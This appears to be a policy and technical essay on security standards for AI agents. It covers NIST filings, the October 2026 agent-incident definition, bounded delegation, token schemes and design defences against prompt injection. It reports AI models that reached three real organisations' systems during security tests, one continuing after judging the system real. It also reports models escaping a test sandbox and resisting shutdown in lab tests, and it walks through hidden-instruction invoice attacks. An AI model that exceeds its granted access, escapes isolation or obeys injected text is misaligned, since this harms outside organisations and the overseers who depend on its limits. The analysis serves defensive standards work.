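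The schemes deal with this by offering a cheaper route. A small merchant can set a 15-minute timer and fill in a questionnaire. A cloud provider can apply for Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report that it may already have, and FedRAMP (2026) gives it 12 months after gaining its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class. But the cheaper route usually provides weaker evidence, and a customer who sees only the word "certified" may not know which route a supplier took.

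Assessors have to read code, invent attacks and defend their judgement to a paying client who disagrees. Few people can do this, as experience with the Common Criteria scheme showed. An assessor who charges the same for both kinds of audit is strongly tempted to do the easier one.

Vendors could reduce the cost by preparing the argument for a payment gateway once and sharing it with all their customers. Each customer's assessor would still have to check the parts that differ between companies.

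## Where do existing control catalogues fail to fit AI agents?

Most security guidance deals with outsiders who attack a system or authorised people who abuse it. In its March 2026 filing to NIST, Anthropic argued that NIST's documents have no category for an AI agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions, when nobody has attacked or misused it.

Many others who answered NIST's request also saw gaps, but they disagreed about how specific any new requirements should be. In October 2026 NIST and two other agencies published a definition that covers some of these cases. By then several AI developers had disclosed incidents involving their own agents. These incidents give some evidence about whether the problem is in the catalogues or in how people check them.

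### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic gives three examples, as illustrations rather than reports of real incidents.

In one example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Suppose 2,000 emails arrived last month and the person has sent 300 in total, 40 of them last month. The user expects the agent to delete 40 emails, but it deletes 2,000 + 300 − 40 = 2,260.

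The usual controls would have passed an audit. The right user had logged in, the agent needed permission to delete emails, and the log would accurately show it carrying out an instruction. A backup would help only after the deletion. The user's wording was also ambiguous, so an auditor reading the log might accept the agent's interpretation.

Another example is an agent that has no access to email but passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The ban on email worked, since the agent never used a mailbox. An auditor would find that the agent's permissions matched the approved list, and a filter on outgoing email would have nothing to examine.

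The last agent has no access to the human resources (HR) system, but it works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The HR system's access controls work, and the agent has permission to read every document it uses. Software that looks for copies of HR records would find none. Part of the problem is an ordinary lapse, because someone left offer letters where they didn't belong. A patient employee could have made the same deductions, and database designers have long known this as the inference problem.

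In the calendar and salary examples, the company restricted access to a system when it cared about a result. It could have written "the agent sends no messages by any route" or "the agent never works out or discloses anyone's pay". Both are properties, and the agents would have violated them.

### Does existing guidance leave these cases out?

Anthropic supports its argument with the scope of five NIST documents:

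- The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning leaves out failures that come from design flaws.
- The draft guidance on misuse of powerful models excludes accidental harm, in a footnote.
- The first draft of the profile for generative AI listed badly specified goals as a risk, but the final version did not.
- The guidance on secure development leaves out how organisations deploy and operate a system.
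- The guide to incident response, SP 800-61, gives seven examples of incidents, and each begins with "an attacker".

Anthropic considers each of these choices reasonable in itself. Together, though, they leave nobody responsible for the agent that deleted too many emails.

It also objects to the definition of an incident that SP 800-61 takes from federal law. Under this definition, an incident jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". The calendar agent arguably had that authority, because its user had given it access to the calendar.

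However, Anthropic discusses only part of the definition of an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the full definition, which also includes events that violate a law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. If a company's policy forbids agents to work out anyone's pay, the salary example is an incident, even though no permissions were violated.

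The gap in the definition is therefore smaller than Anthropic suggests, but a company closes it only by writing the right rule. A rule such as "Agents may not access the HR system" would not be enough. It is hard to think of any policy that the agent broke in the case of the deleted emails.

Anthropic's list also omits SP 800-53, the main federal catalogue of controls. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) discusses that catalogue and two other NIST frameworks. He thinks their advice on logins, logs and limited access still applies to agents, but he finds three gaps. The frameworks assume that a system has a fixed set of weak points and responds predictably to its inputs. They don't specify whose authority prevails among the user, the developer, the platform, the agent and its sub-agents. They also don't address harm that several agents cause together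 when each follows the rules, as with the three sub-agents that together overspend.

Mallah also describes a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses legitimate access to pursue the wrong goal. It might gradually collect data and passwords through steps that are each permitted, so no single step sets off an alarm. He relies partly on laboratory tests in which models resisted shutdown. These tests are better evidence of what models can do than of how often deployed agents do it.

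The research firm Gartner expects harm without an attacker to be common. Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicted that internal policy violations, including misguided behaviour by AI, would cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. The forecast would be difficult to check because, as Porter also observed, organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident.

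### What the filers asked NIST to do

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request in the comments was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and others wanted additions for agents, such as overlays on SP 800-53, and opposed a separate regime. Mallah also wanted extensions, despite the gaps he had found. Extending the frameworks would let a company keep using the procedures it already has for its other systems.

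Many filers also wanted an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every action must pass through and that can block it. The AI company Perplexity, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, were among those arguing that a model's own resistance to prompt injection is not enough. Some filings cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

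Mallah prefers fixed rules outside the model to a second AI that supervises the first, because a fixed rule "does not reason" and so can't be deceived. No email can deceive the payment gateway, although one could still deceive the employee who maintains the supplier file.

An enforcement point is also less effective against the problems in Anthropic's examples than against prompt injection. A component that blocks email would let the calendar invitation through unless someone had thought to write a rule for invitations.

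*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, addresses this problem more directly. The foundation wants NIST to treat oversight of running agents as a separate technical layer, which would intervene when an agent departs from its purpose even though its credentials and permissions are valid. It suggests measuring how far an agent has strayed from its declared intent and setting a "risk budget" for long tasks. The $500 daily limit is a simple risk budget that ordinary software can enforce. Measuring departures from intent is harder because someone must first write the intent down.

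Trade associations, including those for software, telecommunications and consumer electronics companies, asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe particular designs. Their members would bear the cost of detailed rules. Several companies that sell identity services wanted NIST to give agents their own verifiable identities. Because these commenters have a stake in the outcome, the number of comments in favour of an idea is weak evidence that it would work.

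### Should NIST prescribe a design?

Anthropic warned NIST against prescribing designs too early, because developers are still trying many ways for agents to work together and a required design might not suit the systems that eventually prove most secure. Anthropic would rather have NIST develop shared definitions and ways of measuring security, since customers can't currently tell how vulnerable their own use of an agent is to prompt injection.

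Flexible guidance may leave an auditor nothing to check. Suppose a standard required "appropriate, risk-based safeguards" for agents that make payments. One company could install a gateway, another could have a manager review the payments each month, and both could claim to comply. Anthropic concedes that a requirement can be "too broad to be practically effective". Better measurements would help, but an auditor also needs to know what result is good enough.

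Requiring a specific design would make auditing easier but could keep competitors out. Wallsten and Oh Lam regard agent identity as the clearest example. Several companies are promoting their own approaches, and if NIST chose one, every other firm would have to build its products to work with it. The same could happen with a required enforcement layer or a certification scheme.

They don't think a few firms could currently capture the process, because the filers work on many different parts of an agent system and none of those markets is concentrated enough. Only ACT, a trade association for app developers, directly raised the effect on competition. It warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock out small developers.

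A standard that states a property, such as the $500 limit, avoids part of this conflict because it gives the auditor something definite to check without prescribing a design.

Properties can also help when nobody can specify what the user meant. For the deleted emails, a standard could require that any email an agent deletes stays recoverable for 30 days. An auditor could test this by having the agent delete a few emails, then trying to restore them 29 days later. The agent might still misunderstand its instructions, but the user would have 30 days to notice and restore the emails.

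### The October 2026 key practices

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten key practices on 16 October 2026, according to the National Law Review. The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that use such agents.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

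This gives a name to much of what Anthropic said was missing. Applied to the cases above and to the accounts-payable agent, the definition would probably work out as follows:

| Case | Is it an SI control incident? |
|---|---|
| An agent without email access sends a message through a calendar invitation | Yes, if the ban on email implied a ban on messages and the action was significant |
| Three sub-agents pay out $600 in a day | Yes, if $100 over the limit is significant |
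| An agent deletes 2,260 emails when the user meant 40 | Unclear, because the user did tell it to delete emails |
| A hidden sentence in an invoice makes the agent send $480 to a thief | No, because an attacker instructed the payment |

Including implicit policies means a company doesn't have to foresee every route an agent might take. But two assessors could reasonably disagree about what its policies imply, so a company that wants a clear answer still has to write its rules down.

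In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. He also objects that the agencies' list of what to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems, and that the practices are not addressed to the outside organisations that agents may harm. His company may benefit from wider monitoring, but the point matters for the accounts-payable agent, because the bank's record of each payment is evidence that the agent can't alter.

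The exclusion is defensible because prompt injection is an attack, and security teams already have procedures for attacks. The remedies may also differ. A company might respond to an injection by changing which emails the agent reads, and to an uninstructed action by changing the model or its instructions.

A company often has to start responding to an incident before it knows the cause. An employee who notices a strange payment of $480 can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection, and that an incident can be hard to reproduce because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions.

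Many of the practices the agencies recommend would help in either case, such as giving agents only the access they need, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. The exclusion matters more for reporting, because the agencies ask organisations to share information about SI control incidents with the government. An organisation that doesn't want to report an incident has some incentive to conclude that an injection caused it.

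MeriTalk reported that NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This could bring the two kinds of incident together, but NIST has set no deadlines.

### Isolation that existed only on paper

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a simulated network during security exercises run by an outside company, Irregular.

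Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, and two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

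These incidents partly fit Anthropic's March argument, since nobody had attacked the models or set out to misuse them. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes the company's conclusion that the models "did what their evaluation asked", mostly while wrongly believing that the systems they reached were simulated. In one incident, however, a model continued after concluding that it was probably in a real system, so the wrong belief doesn't fully explain what happened.

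The incidents also differ from the three examples in the filing because the models had no permission to enter the three organisations' systems. Each was therefore a cybersecurity incident even under the part of the legal definition that Anthropic had criticised, and NIST did not need a new category to describe what happened to the victims.

The catalogues already included the relevant control, cutting a test machine off from the internet, and both companies believed it was in place. Of the assessment methods in SP 800-53A, only a test, such as trying to reach an outside website from one of the machines, would have revealed the connection. An assessor who examined the instructions would have read that there was no internet access, and one who interviewed staff at either company would have heard the same.

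The incidents are therefore stronger evidence for better checking than for longer lists of controls. "The test machines can't reach the internet" is a property that one successful connection would refute. Testing this takes a few minutes, so an organisation could repeat the test before every set of exercises in case someone has changed the settings.

Several of the October practices would have helped. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations, and to give agents instructions that state the limits of the task. Anthropic's instructions had placed no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information. According to the National Law Review's summary, after an incident organisations should confirm that network restrictions, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent, and check that the strengthened controls would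 have caught the original incident.

Log retention matters too, because organisations may discover incidents late. According to the TechRadar article, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, about half of which affected outsiders. In one case, Google took about four months to confirm a breach. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim could follow its own retention policy and still have no evidence left by the time the developer notified it.

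A simple connection test would not have prevented every incident that summer. Anthropic had begun its review after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's environment was isolated, but the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. An auditor could have tried to open an outside website from that environment, failed, and wrongly concluded that the models couldn't get out.

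## What exactly does bounded delegation require?

Bounded delegation means that an agent, together with every agent it starts, acts only within the limits on scope, time and amount that its principal has set. The company in the example wants this from its accounts-payable agent. A standard would need a more exact definition, because a reader could think the limits apply to each agent separately. If they were applied that way, the company could lose several times the amount it intended to risk.

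### The definition, clause by clause

When the company sets up the agent, it issues a grant, which is a record of the authority it is handing over. The grant contains four limits:

- The scope S is the set of actions the agent may take and the resources it may use. Here it contains reading the mailbox, looking up suppliers, and paying approved suppliers at the accounts on file.
- The expiry t is the moment when the authority ends, say midnight on 31 December.
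- The budget b is the most that the agent may spend, in this case $500 a day.
- The remaining depth d is the number of further levels of delegation. The company sets d = 1, so the agent may start sub-agents but they may not start any of their own.

Each time the agent starts a sub-agent, it issues a sub-grant with its own scope S′, expiry t′ and depth d′. Delegation is bounded if six clauses hold:

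1. Scope: S′ ⊆ S. The sub-agent may do only things that the agent itself may do.
2. Expiry: t′ ≤ t. The sub-agent's authority ends no later than the agent's.
3. Depth: d′ < d. An agent whose grant has d = 0 can't issue sub-grants.
4. Budget: the holder of a grant and all its descendants together spend no more than b.
5. Tracing: every action traces to a live grant, meaning one that has neither expired nor been revoked, and through it to an identified principal.
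6. Revocation: when someone revokes a grant, every grant descended from it stops working within a stated time.

The clauses on scope, expiry and depth are forms of attenuation, the rule that whoever passes authority on may narrow it but never widen it. All six clauses are safety properties, so an auditor with a complete log can detect a breach of any of them.

The depth clause keeps chains of agents short, which makes actions easier to trace. It does not limit the number of sub-agents. With d = 1, the agent could still start a thousand, so a company that wants no more than three at a time has to specify that limit separately.

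The scope clause has a complication. Suppose the agent copies the list of approved suppliers into a sub-grant at 9 a.m. and an employee removes one of them at noon. The sub-grant was within the agent's scope when the agent issued it, but now it is wider. The payment gateway can deal with this by checking every grant in the chain whenever a sub-agent acts. If the scopes from the company's grant down to the sub-agent's are S₀, S₁, …, Sₖ, the sub-agent can then do only what is in

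S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ

A sub-grant that someone has written too broadly does no harm under this rule, because the limits above it still apply.

### Three sub-agents with $500 each

Suppose the agent shares thirty invoices among three sub-agents and copies its own limit of $500 a day into every sub-grant. An auditor who compares the sub-grants with the company's grant finds nothing wrong, since no cap is higher than $500. But together the three sub-agents can pay out 3 × $500 = $1,500 a day. If the company had set d = 2 and each sub-agent started three more on the same terms, the 12 sub-agents could spend $6,000 a day.

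The mistake is to treat the budget like the scope or the expiry. Three sub-agents that may each pay the paper supplier still can't pay anyone else, and three grants that expire on 31 December all end on the same day. Spending adds up, so comparing one sub-grant at a time with its parent can't reveal the problem. The same is true of anything that agents use up, such as computing time or a quota of emails. The budget clause therefore has to refer to a sum. If x(h) is today's spending under grant h, every grant g must satisfy

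Σ x(h) ≤ b(g), where h runs over g and all its descendants

The company can meet this requirement by splitting the budget. The agent gives each sub-agent a share, and the shares plus whatever it keeps for itself must not exceed $500. An even split is $166.66 each, with two cents left over. Separate gateways can enforce the three shares without communicating, which is useful if the sub-agents spend through different services.

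Splitting the budget can leave money unused. If one of the invoices is for $300, no sub-agent can pay it, even on a day when nobody has spent anything. The agent could move money between sub-agents, but it has to track what each one has spent. If it shuts down a sub-agent that has spent $100 and gives the replacement a fresh $166.66, the day's total could reach almost $600.

Alternatively, the sub-agents can share one counter, such as the payment gateway's running total. Whichever sub-agent has the $300 invoice can then pay it.

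A shared counter has drawbacks too. Every payment has to wait for it, and if it fails, all payments stop. One sub-agent with large invoices can use up the day's money before the others start. If an attacker takes control of one sub-agent through a hidden instruction, the attacker can get up to $500 instead of $166.66. The gateway also needs a rule for when it sends a payment and the bank's reply never arrives. To stay within the limit, it has to count the money as spent unless it later receives confirmation that the payment failed.

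The company can combine the two repairs by giving each sub-agent a cap of $200 and also keeping a shared counter of $500. When a sub-agent requests a payment of a dollars, the gateway looks at every grant g in the chain from that sub-agent up to the company and checks that

s(g) + a ≤ b(g)

where s(g) is the amount that g's holder and its descendants have already spent that day. If every check passes, the gateway adds a to each total. A thief who controls one sub-agent can now take at most $200, but the $300 invoice is once more too large for any sub-agent to pay. For a company with a single bank account, the shared counter is probably the better basis, since all the payments have to reach the same bank anyway.

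### The confused deputy

An agent can also use authority that nobody gave it by getting a more powerful program to act for it. Norm Hardy described an early case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, which rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

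The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not distinguish between them when it opened a file by name. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Capabilities also suit attenuation, because someone who can read and write a file can pass on a capability that only allows reading.

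The accounts-payable agent could become a confused deputy in a similar way. Suppose one sub-agent may read invoices but not pay them. It asks the agent to pay invoice 1042, and the agent does so under its own grant. The sub-agent's scope has not widened and the payment traces to a live grant, yet the sub-agent has caused a payment it had no authority to make. Sometimes the company wants this, since the purpose of reading invoices is to pay them. In that case the agent has to treat the sub-agent's message as information and apply the company's payment rules itself. If the message is meant as an order, the sub-agent's own grant should accompany it so the gateway can check whether that grant allows payments.

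Prompt injection creates much the same problem. The thief who writes the email has no authority over the company's bank account, but the agent does. A payment tool that accepts any account number resembles the compiler that accepted any file name. Restricting the tool to accounts on file limits the agent's authority as a capability would. Capabilities are less help against an approved supplier who sends an invoice for goods that never arrived, because the agent is authorized to pay that supplier.

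Longer delegation chains make it harder to tell whose authority an agent is using. A group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, warned in the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that systems with several agents often secure only the connection between one agent and the next. They don't pass along the identity of whoever made the original request, so an attacker who takes over one agent can impersonate others. If one agent has access to email and another to the finance system, an agent that can impersonate both effectively has access to both systems, even if each grant is within its bounds.

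### Can anyone predict where a right will end up?

Even when each program follows the rules, a right might reach someone unexpected after a long series of transfers. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied whether this can be predicted. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that the row's user or program has over the column's resource. Commands change the table. One might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, and others create or remove rows and columns. The researchers asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

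They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands. Their proof makes the table behave like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that works on an unlimited tape. Each new row represents another square of the tape, the rights in it record what is written there, and the commands carry out the machine's steps. The right in question appears in a new cell only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a machine halts, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

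People can still analyse many particular systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that an algorithm exists if each command makes only one change to the table. In 1977, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder found a fast method for a system with a few fixed rules for passing on rights.

The undecidability proof depends on an unlimited supply of new rows, and agents that can start other agents provide one. Bounded delegation avoids this problem by restricting what goes into a new row. A sub-agent's scope must be a subset of its parent's, so if the parent's scope lies within S, the sub-agent's does too. The company's agent starts with S, so by induction no agent descended from it ever holds a right outside S, however many there are. An auditor needs to examine the rule for issuing sub-grants, not every possible sequence of transfers.

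This argument covers only the rights granted to agents. If an employee has left the bank password in a file that a sub-agent is allowed to read, the sub-agent can obtain a right that nobody granted. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that agents with strictly limited access may look for forgotten credentials of this kind.

The argument also requires that someone can compare two scopes. This is easy when the scopes are lists of suppliers, but if a scope can be any program that answers yes or no to each request, no algorithm can always determine whether one scope lies within another. A standard could require scopes to be written in a simple language, or require the gateway to check each action against every grant in the chain, so that nobody has to compare scopes.

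### What today's identity technology supplies

Agents commonly receive their authority as tokens, which are data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. Many of these come from OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. Several extensions to OAuth and some alternatives supply parts of bounded delegation.

Ordinary OAuth tokens describe scope with short labels, such as "payments". Rich authorization requests, an extension from 2023, allow much more detail. In one example from the specification, a program requests permission for a single payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. This is precise enough for the scope clause, provided the bank understands the same fields.

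OAuth token exchange, from 2020, lets an agent exchange its token for a new one for a sub-agent. The new token can record that the sub-agent is acting on the company's authority, and can list earlier actors. However, the specification lets the issuing server decide whether the new token is any narrower than the old one. It also requires services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, and it does not guarantee that revoking the old token will cancel the new one. A company could use token exchange to implement several of the clauses, but an auditor can infer little about whether the company's delegation is bounded from its use of token exchange alone.

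The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and finally to an outside service's agent. The last service may see only that "Agent D" made the request. The foundation blames existing token formats for not recording such chains cleanly. Token exchange has a place to record the earlier actors, so part of the problem is that systems don't fill it in or pass it on. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that would carry authorisation information along the whole chain and help ensure that each step narrows the authorisation.

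Macaroons build attenuation into the token itself. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a token that carries a list of restrictions and a signature. They used a function called HMAC, which combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. If the gateway has the key K, the signatures are

sig₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

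sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has a macaroon that lets it pay approved suppliers. It can add the restriction "invoices 1 to 10 only", use its current signature as the key to compute a new one, and give the sub-agent the extended list of restrictions with the new signature. The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way. To remove the invoice restriction, it would need the earlier signature, which it never received. The gateway uses K to recompute the signatures and allows a payment only if every restriction holds, so the sub-agent's authority is the intersection of all the limits in the chain.

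The agent can add restrictions to a macaroon without contacting the gateway, which is fast but makes tracing harder. The gateway can check that a payment request carries a valid macaroon, but it can't identify the sender unless one of the restrictions names the sub-agent and requires it to prove its identity.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme specifically for AI agents that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with three linked tokens. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user has authorised the agent and states the limits. A service can check all three before it acts. The paper also proposes letting users describe limits in ordinary language, which software would turn into precise access rules that people could review.

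None of these tokens can enforce the $500 limit alone. A signed token is fixed, so it can state the budget but can't record how much of it is left. If a service counts each copy separately, three copies of a token that allows $500 a day allow $1,500 a day. Some service has to keep the shared total and recognise which tokens count toward it.

### Identity and revocation in practice

Tracing can fail even when good tokens are available, because users often give agents their passwords and login sessions. The OpenID Foundation considers this the most pressing security threat from agents. Its members reported that private equity firms had let AI assistants log in as partners to examine companies the firms might buy, and that agents at insurers had decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are anecdotes from people who develop identity systems, and the foundation gives no figures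 for how common the practice is, but NIST also reports that sharing credentials with agents has quickly become common.

Giving an agent its own name is not enough, because someone may replace the model or code behind that name. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes tying a short-lived identity to facts that a service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. Tokens also need protection from theft, because anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and the log will then record the wrong agent. NIST points to a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes the sender prove that it holds a secret key as well as the token.

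The revocation clause depends heavily on how long tokens last. Suppose services can't look up which grants the company has revoked, and tokens last five minutes. If the company revokes the agent's grant just after the agent has received a new token, the agent can continue for almost five minutes. Without the expiry clause, the agent could issue a five-minute token to a sub-agent shortly before its own expires, and the sub-agent's token would still work nearly ten minutes after the revocation. A third level of agents could continue for nearly 15 minutes. The expiry clause requires t′ ≤ t, so no sub-agent's token outlasts its parent's, and all the tokens expire within five minutes of the revocation.

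To meet a 60-second deadline, the company would need tokens that last no more than a minute, or a gateway that checks each payment against a list of revoked grants. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes, and it wants guidance to state maximum lifetimes. Its members have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months. The Coalition for Secure AI aims for revocation "within operational limits", but an auditor can't check that without a specific time limit.

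### NIST's identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is working on many of these problems. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how the NCCoE should approach them. They asked how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a person. They also asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs that link their actions to a human authorisation.

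The NCCoE planned to try existing standards before developing new ones. Its candidates included OAuth; SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; and Next Generation Access Control, which has built-in support for delegation. Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control over them. That stage would cover the accounts-payable agent and its sub-agents, but not an agent that a supplier sends to negotiate with them.

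NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said more people favoured adapting current standards than replacing them. The NCCoE also decided to include consumers' agents. In September it outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. The project remains open to comment, and the NCCoE promises on its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page to release material and review feedback on a rolling basis.

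Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets on 27 October with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update describes the tenets in groups, which correspond to the six clauses as follows:

| What the tenets ask for | Clause |
|---|---|
| Every agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | Tracing |
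| Access is minimal | Scope |
| Access is temporary | Expiry |
| Access is revocable | Revocation, once a standard adds a deadline |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try, and access decisions are deterministic | None alone, but this helps to enforce them all |
| A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows its actions | Tracing |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | None |

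Delegation is also one of the tenets, and according to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions together. In the example of the sub-agent that requests a payment, the gateway has to identify the party behind the request, that party's access has to be narrow, and the decision has to follow fixed rules.

Biometric Update does not mention a combined budget or a limit on delegation depth. A standard should state both, even though minimal access arguably implies them. A company could give three sub-agents separate identities, narrow scopes and short-lived tokens, and record everything they do, but still let them spend a combined $1,500.

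The tenets are a blueprint for the NCCoE's demonstrations, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. The NCCoE plans to end the project with a practice guide on building example systems. The guide could help a company implement the clauses, but an auditor would still have to test whether the company's own system stays within its bounds.

### Permitted steps that add up to something unwanted

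An agent can respect all six clauses and still do something that its principal would have refused. Suppose the company also lets the accounts-payable agent write to suppliers about their invoices. The agent notices that one supplier charges $40 for a box of paper and another charges $46. It tells the second supplier about the first one's price and asks for a discount, but the company had promised to keep the first supplier's prices confidential. The agent had permission to read both invoices and to write to both suppliers. It spent nothing, and every step in the log traces back to a live grant.

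A scope lists the actions an agent may take and allows them in any order or combination. In a similar case, Anthropic's agent worked out salaries from documents it was allowed to read. Booth and colleagues raised part of this problem when they asked how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined, and whether a user who may see the separate pieces may also see the result.

The company could narrow the scopes by using a separate sub-agent for each supplier, so that no sub-agent can read another supplier's invoices. This would keep the price confidential as long as no other agent received information from more than one of them. But it would also prevent the sub-agents from detecting that two suppliers had billed the company for the same delivery, and detecting this is one reason to have an agent read all the invoices.

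Another approach is to attach a purpose to the grant. *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a filing to the NCCoE by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposed binding an agent's permissions to a human's declared intent. This would help if the agent started doing something unrelated to invoices. It would help less here, since asking for a discount fits an intent such as "pay our suppliers and keep costs down", and the manager who wrote that may not have been thinking about confidentiality.

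A person could approve each message before the agent sends it. NIST warns that frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without reading, much as some users approve a thief's login after a flood of notifications. It mentions a possible solution, approved "flight plans", in which a manager would review the agent's planned actions together. The manager would get fewer requests and could more easily see a bad combination of actions. But the accounts-payable agent decides what to do next partly based on the emails it receives, so it can't always provide a complete plan in advance.

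The company could also forbid the particular combination with a rule that no message to one supplier may reveal anything from another supplier's invoices. This rule restricts where information goes after the agent has read it, and a list of permitted actions can't express that.

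## Which other properties could a standard name, and can they be enforced?

Bounded delegation limits an agent's authority, but an agent within those limits could still follow a thief's instructions or keep working after its owner orders it to stop. A standard could name further properties that rule out such behavior. Software outside the model can enforce much of each property, though the agent can usually do less as a result.

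### Keeping untrusted text out of protected decisions

One such property is that untrusted text can't add a protected action to an agent's plan or supply a protected action's protected details. For the accounts-payable agent, the untrusted text is the suppliers' emails, the protected action is a payment, and the protected detail is the bank account that receives it. This property is weaker than noninterference, because an email can still affect which of the planned payments the agent makes.

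Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), enforces a property of this kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. In the accounts-payable agent they would work as follows:

1. A manager asks the agent to pay today's invoices. A "privileged" model sees this request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that reads the new emails, extracts the supplier and amount from each, looks up the supplier's account and sends the payment.
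2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as a name and an amount.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
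5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an email contains a hidden sentence asking for $480 to go to a new account. The sentence may deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't call the payment tool, and the program is already written, so the sentence can't change it. The attack could still succeed if the program takes account numbers from emails instead of the supplier file. A policy that refuses any account number tagged as coming from an email would stop it.

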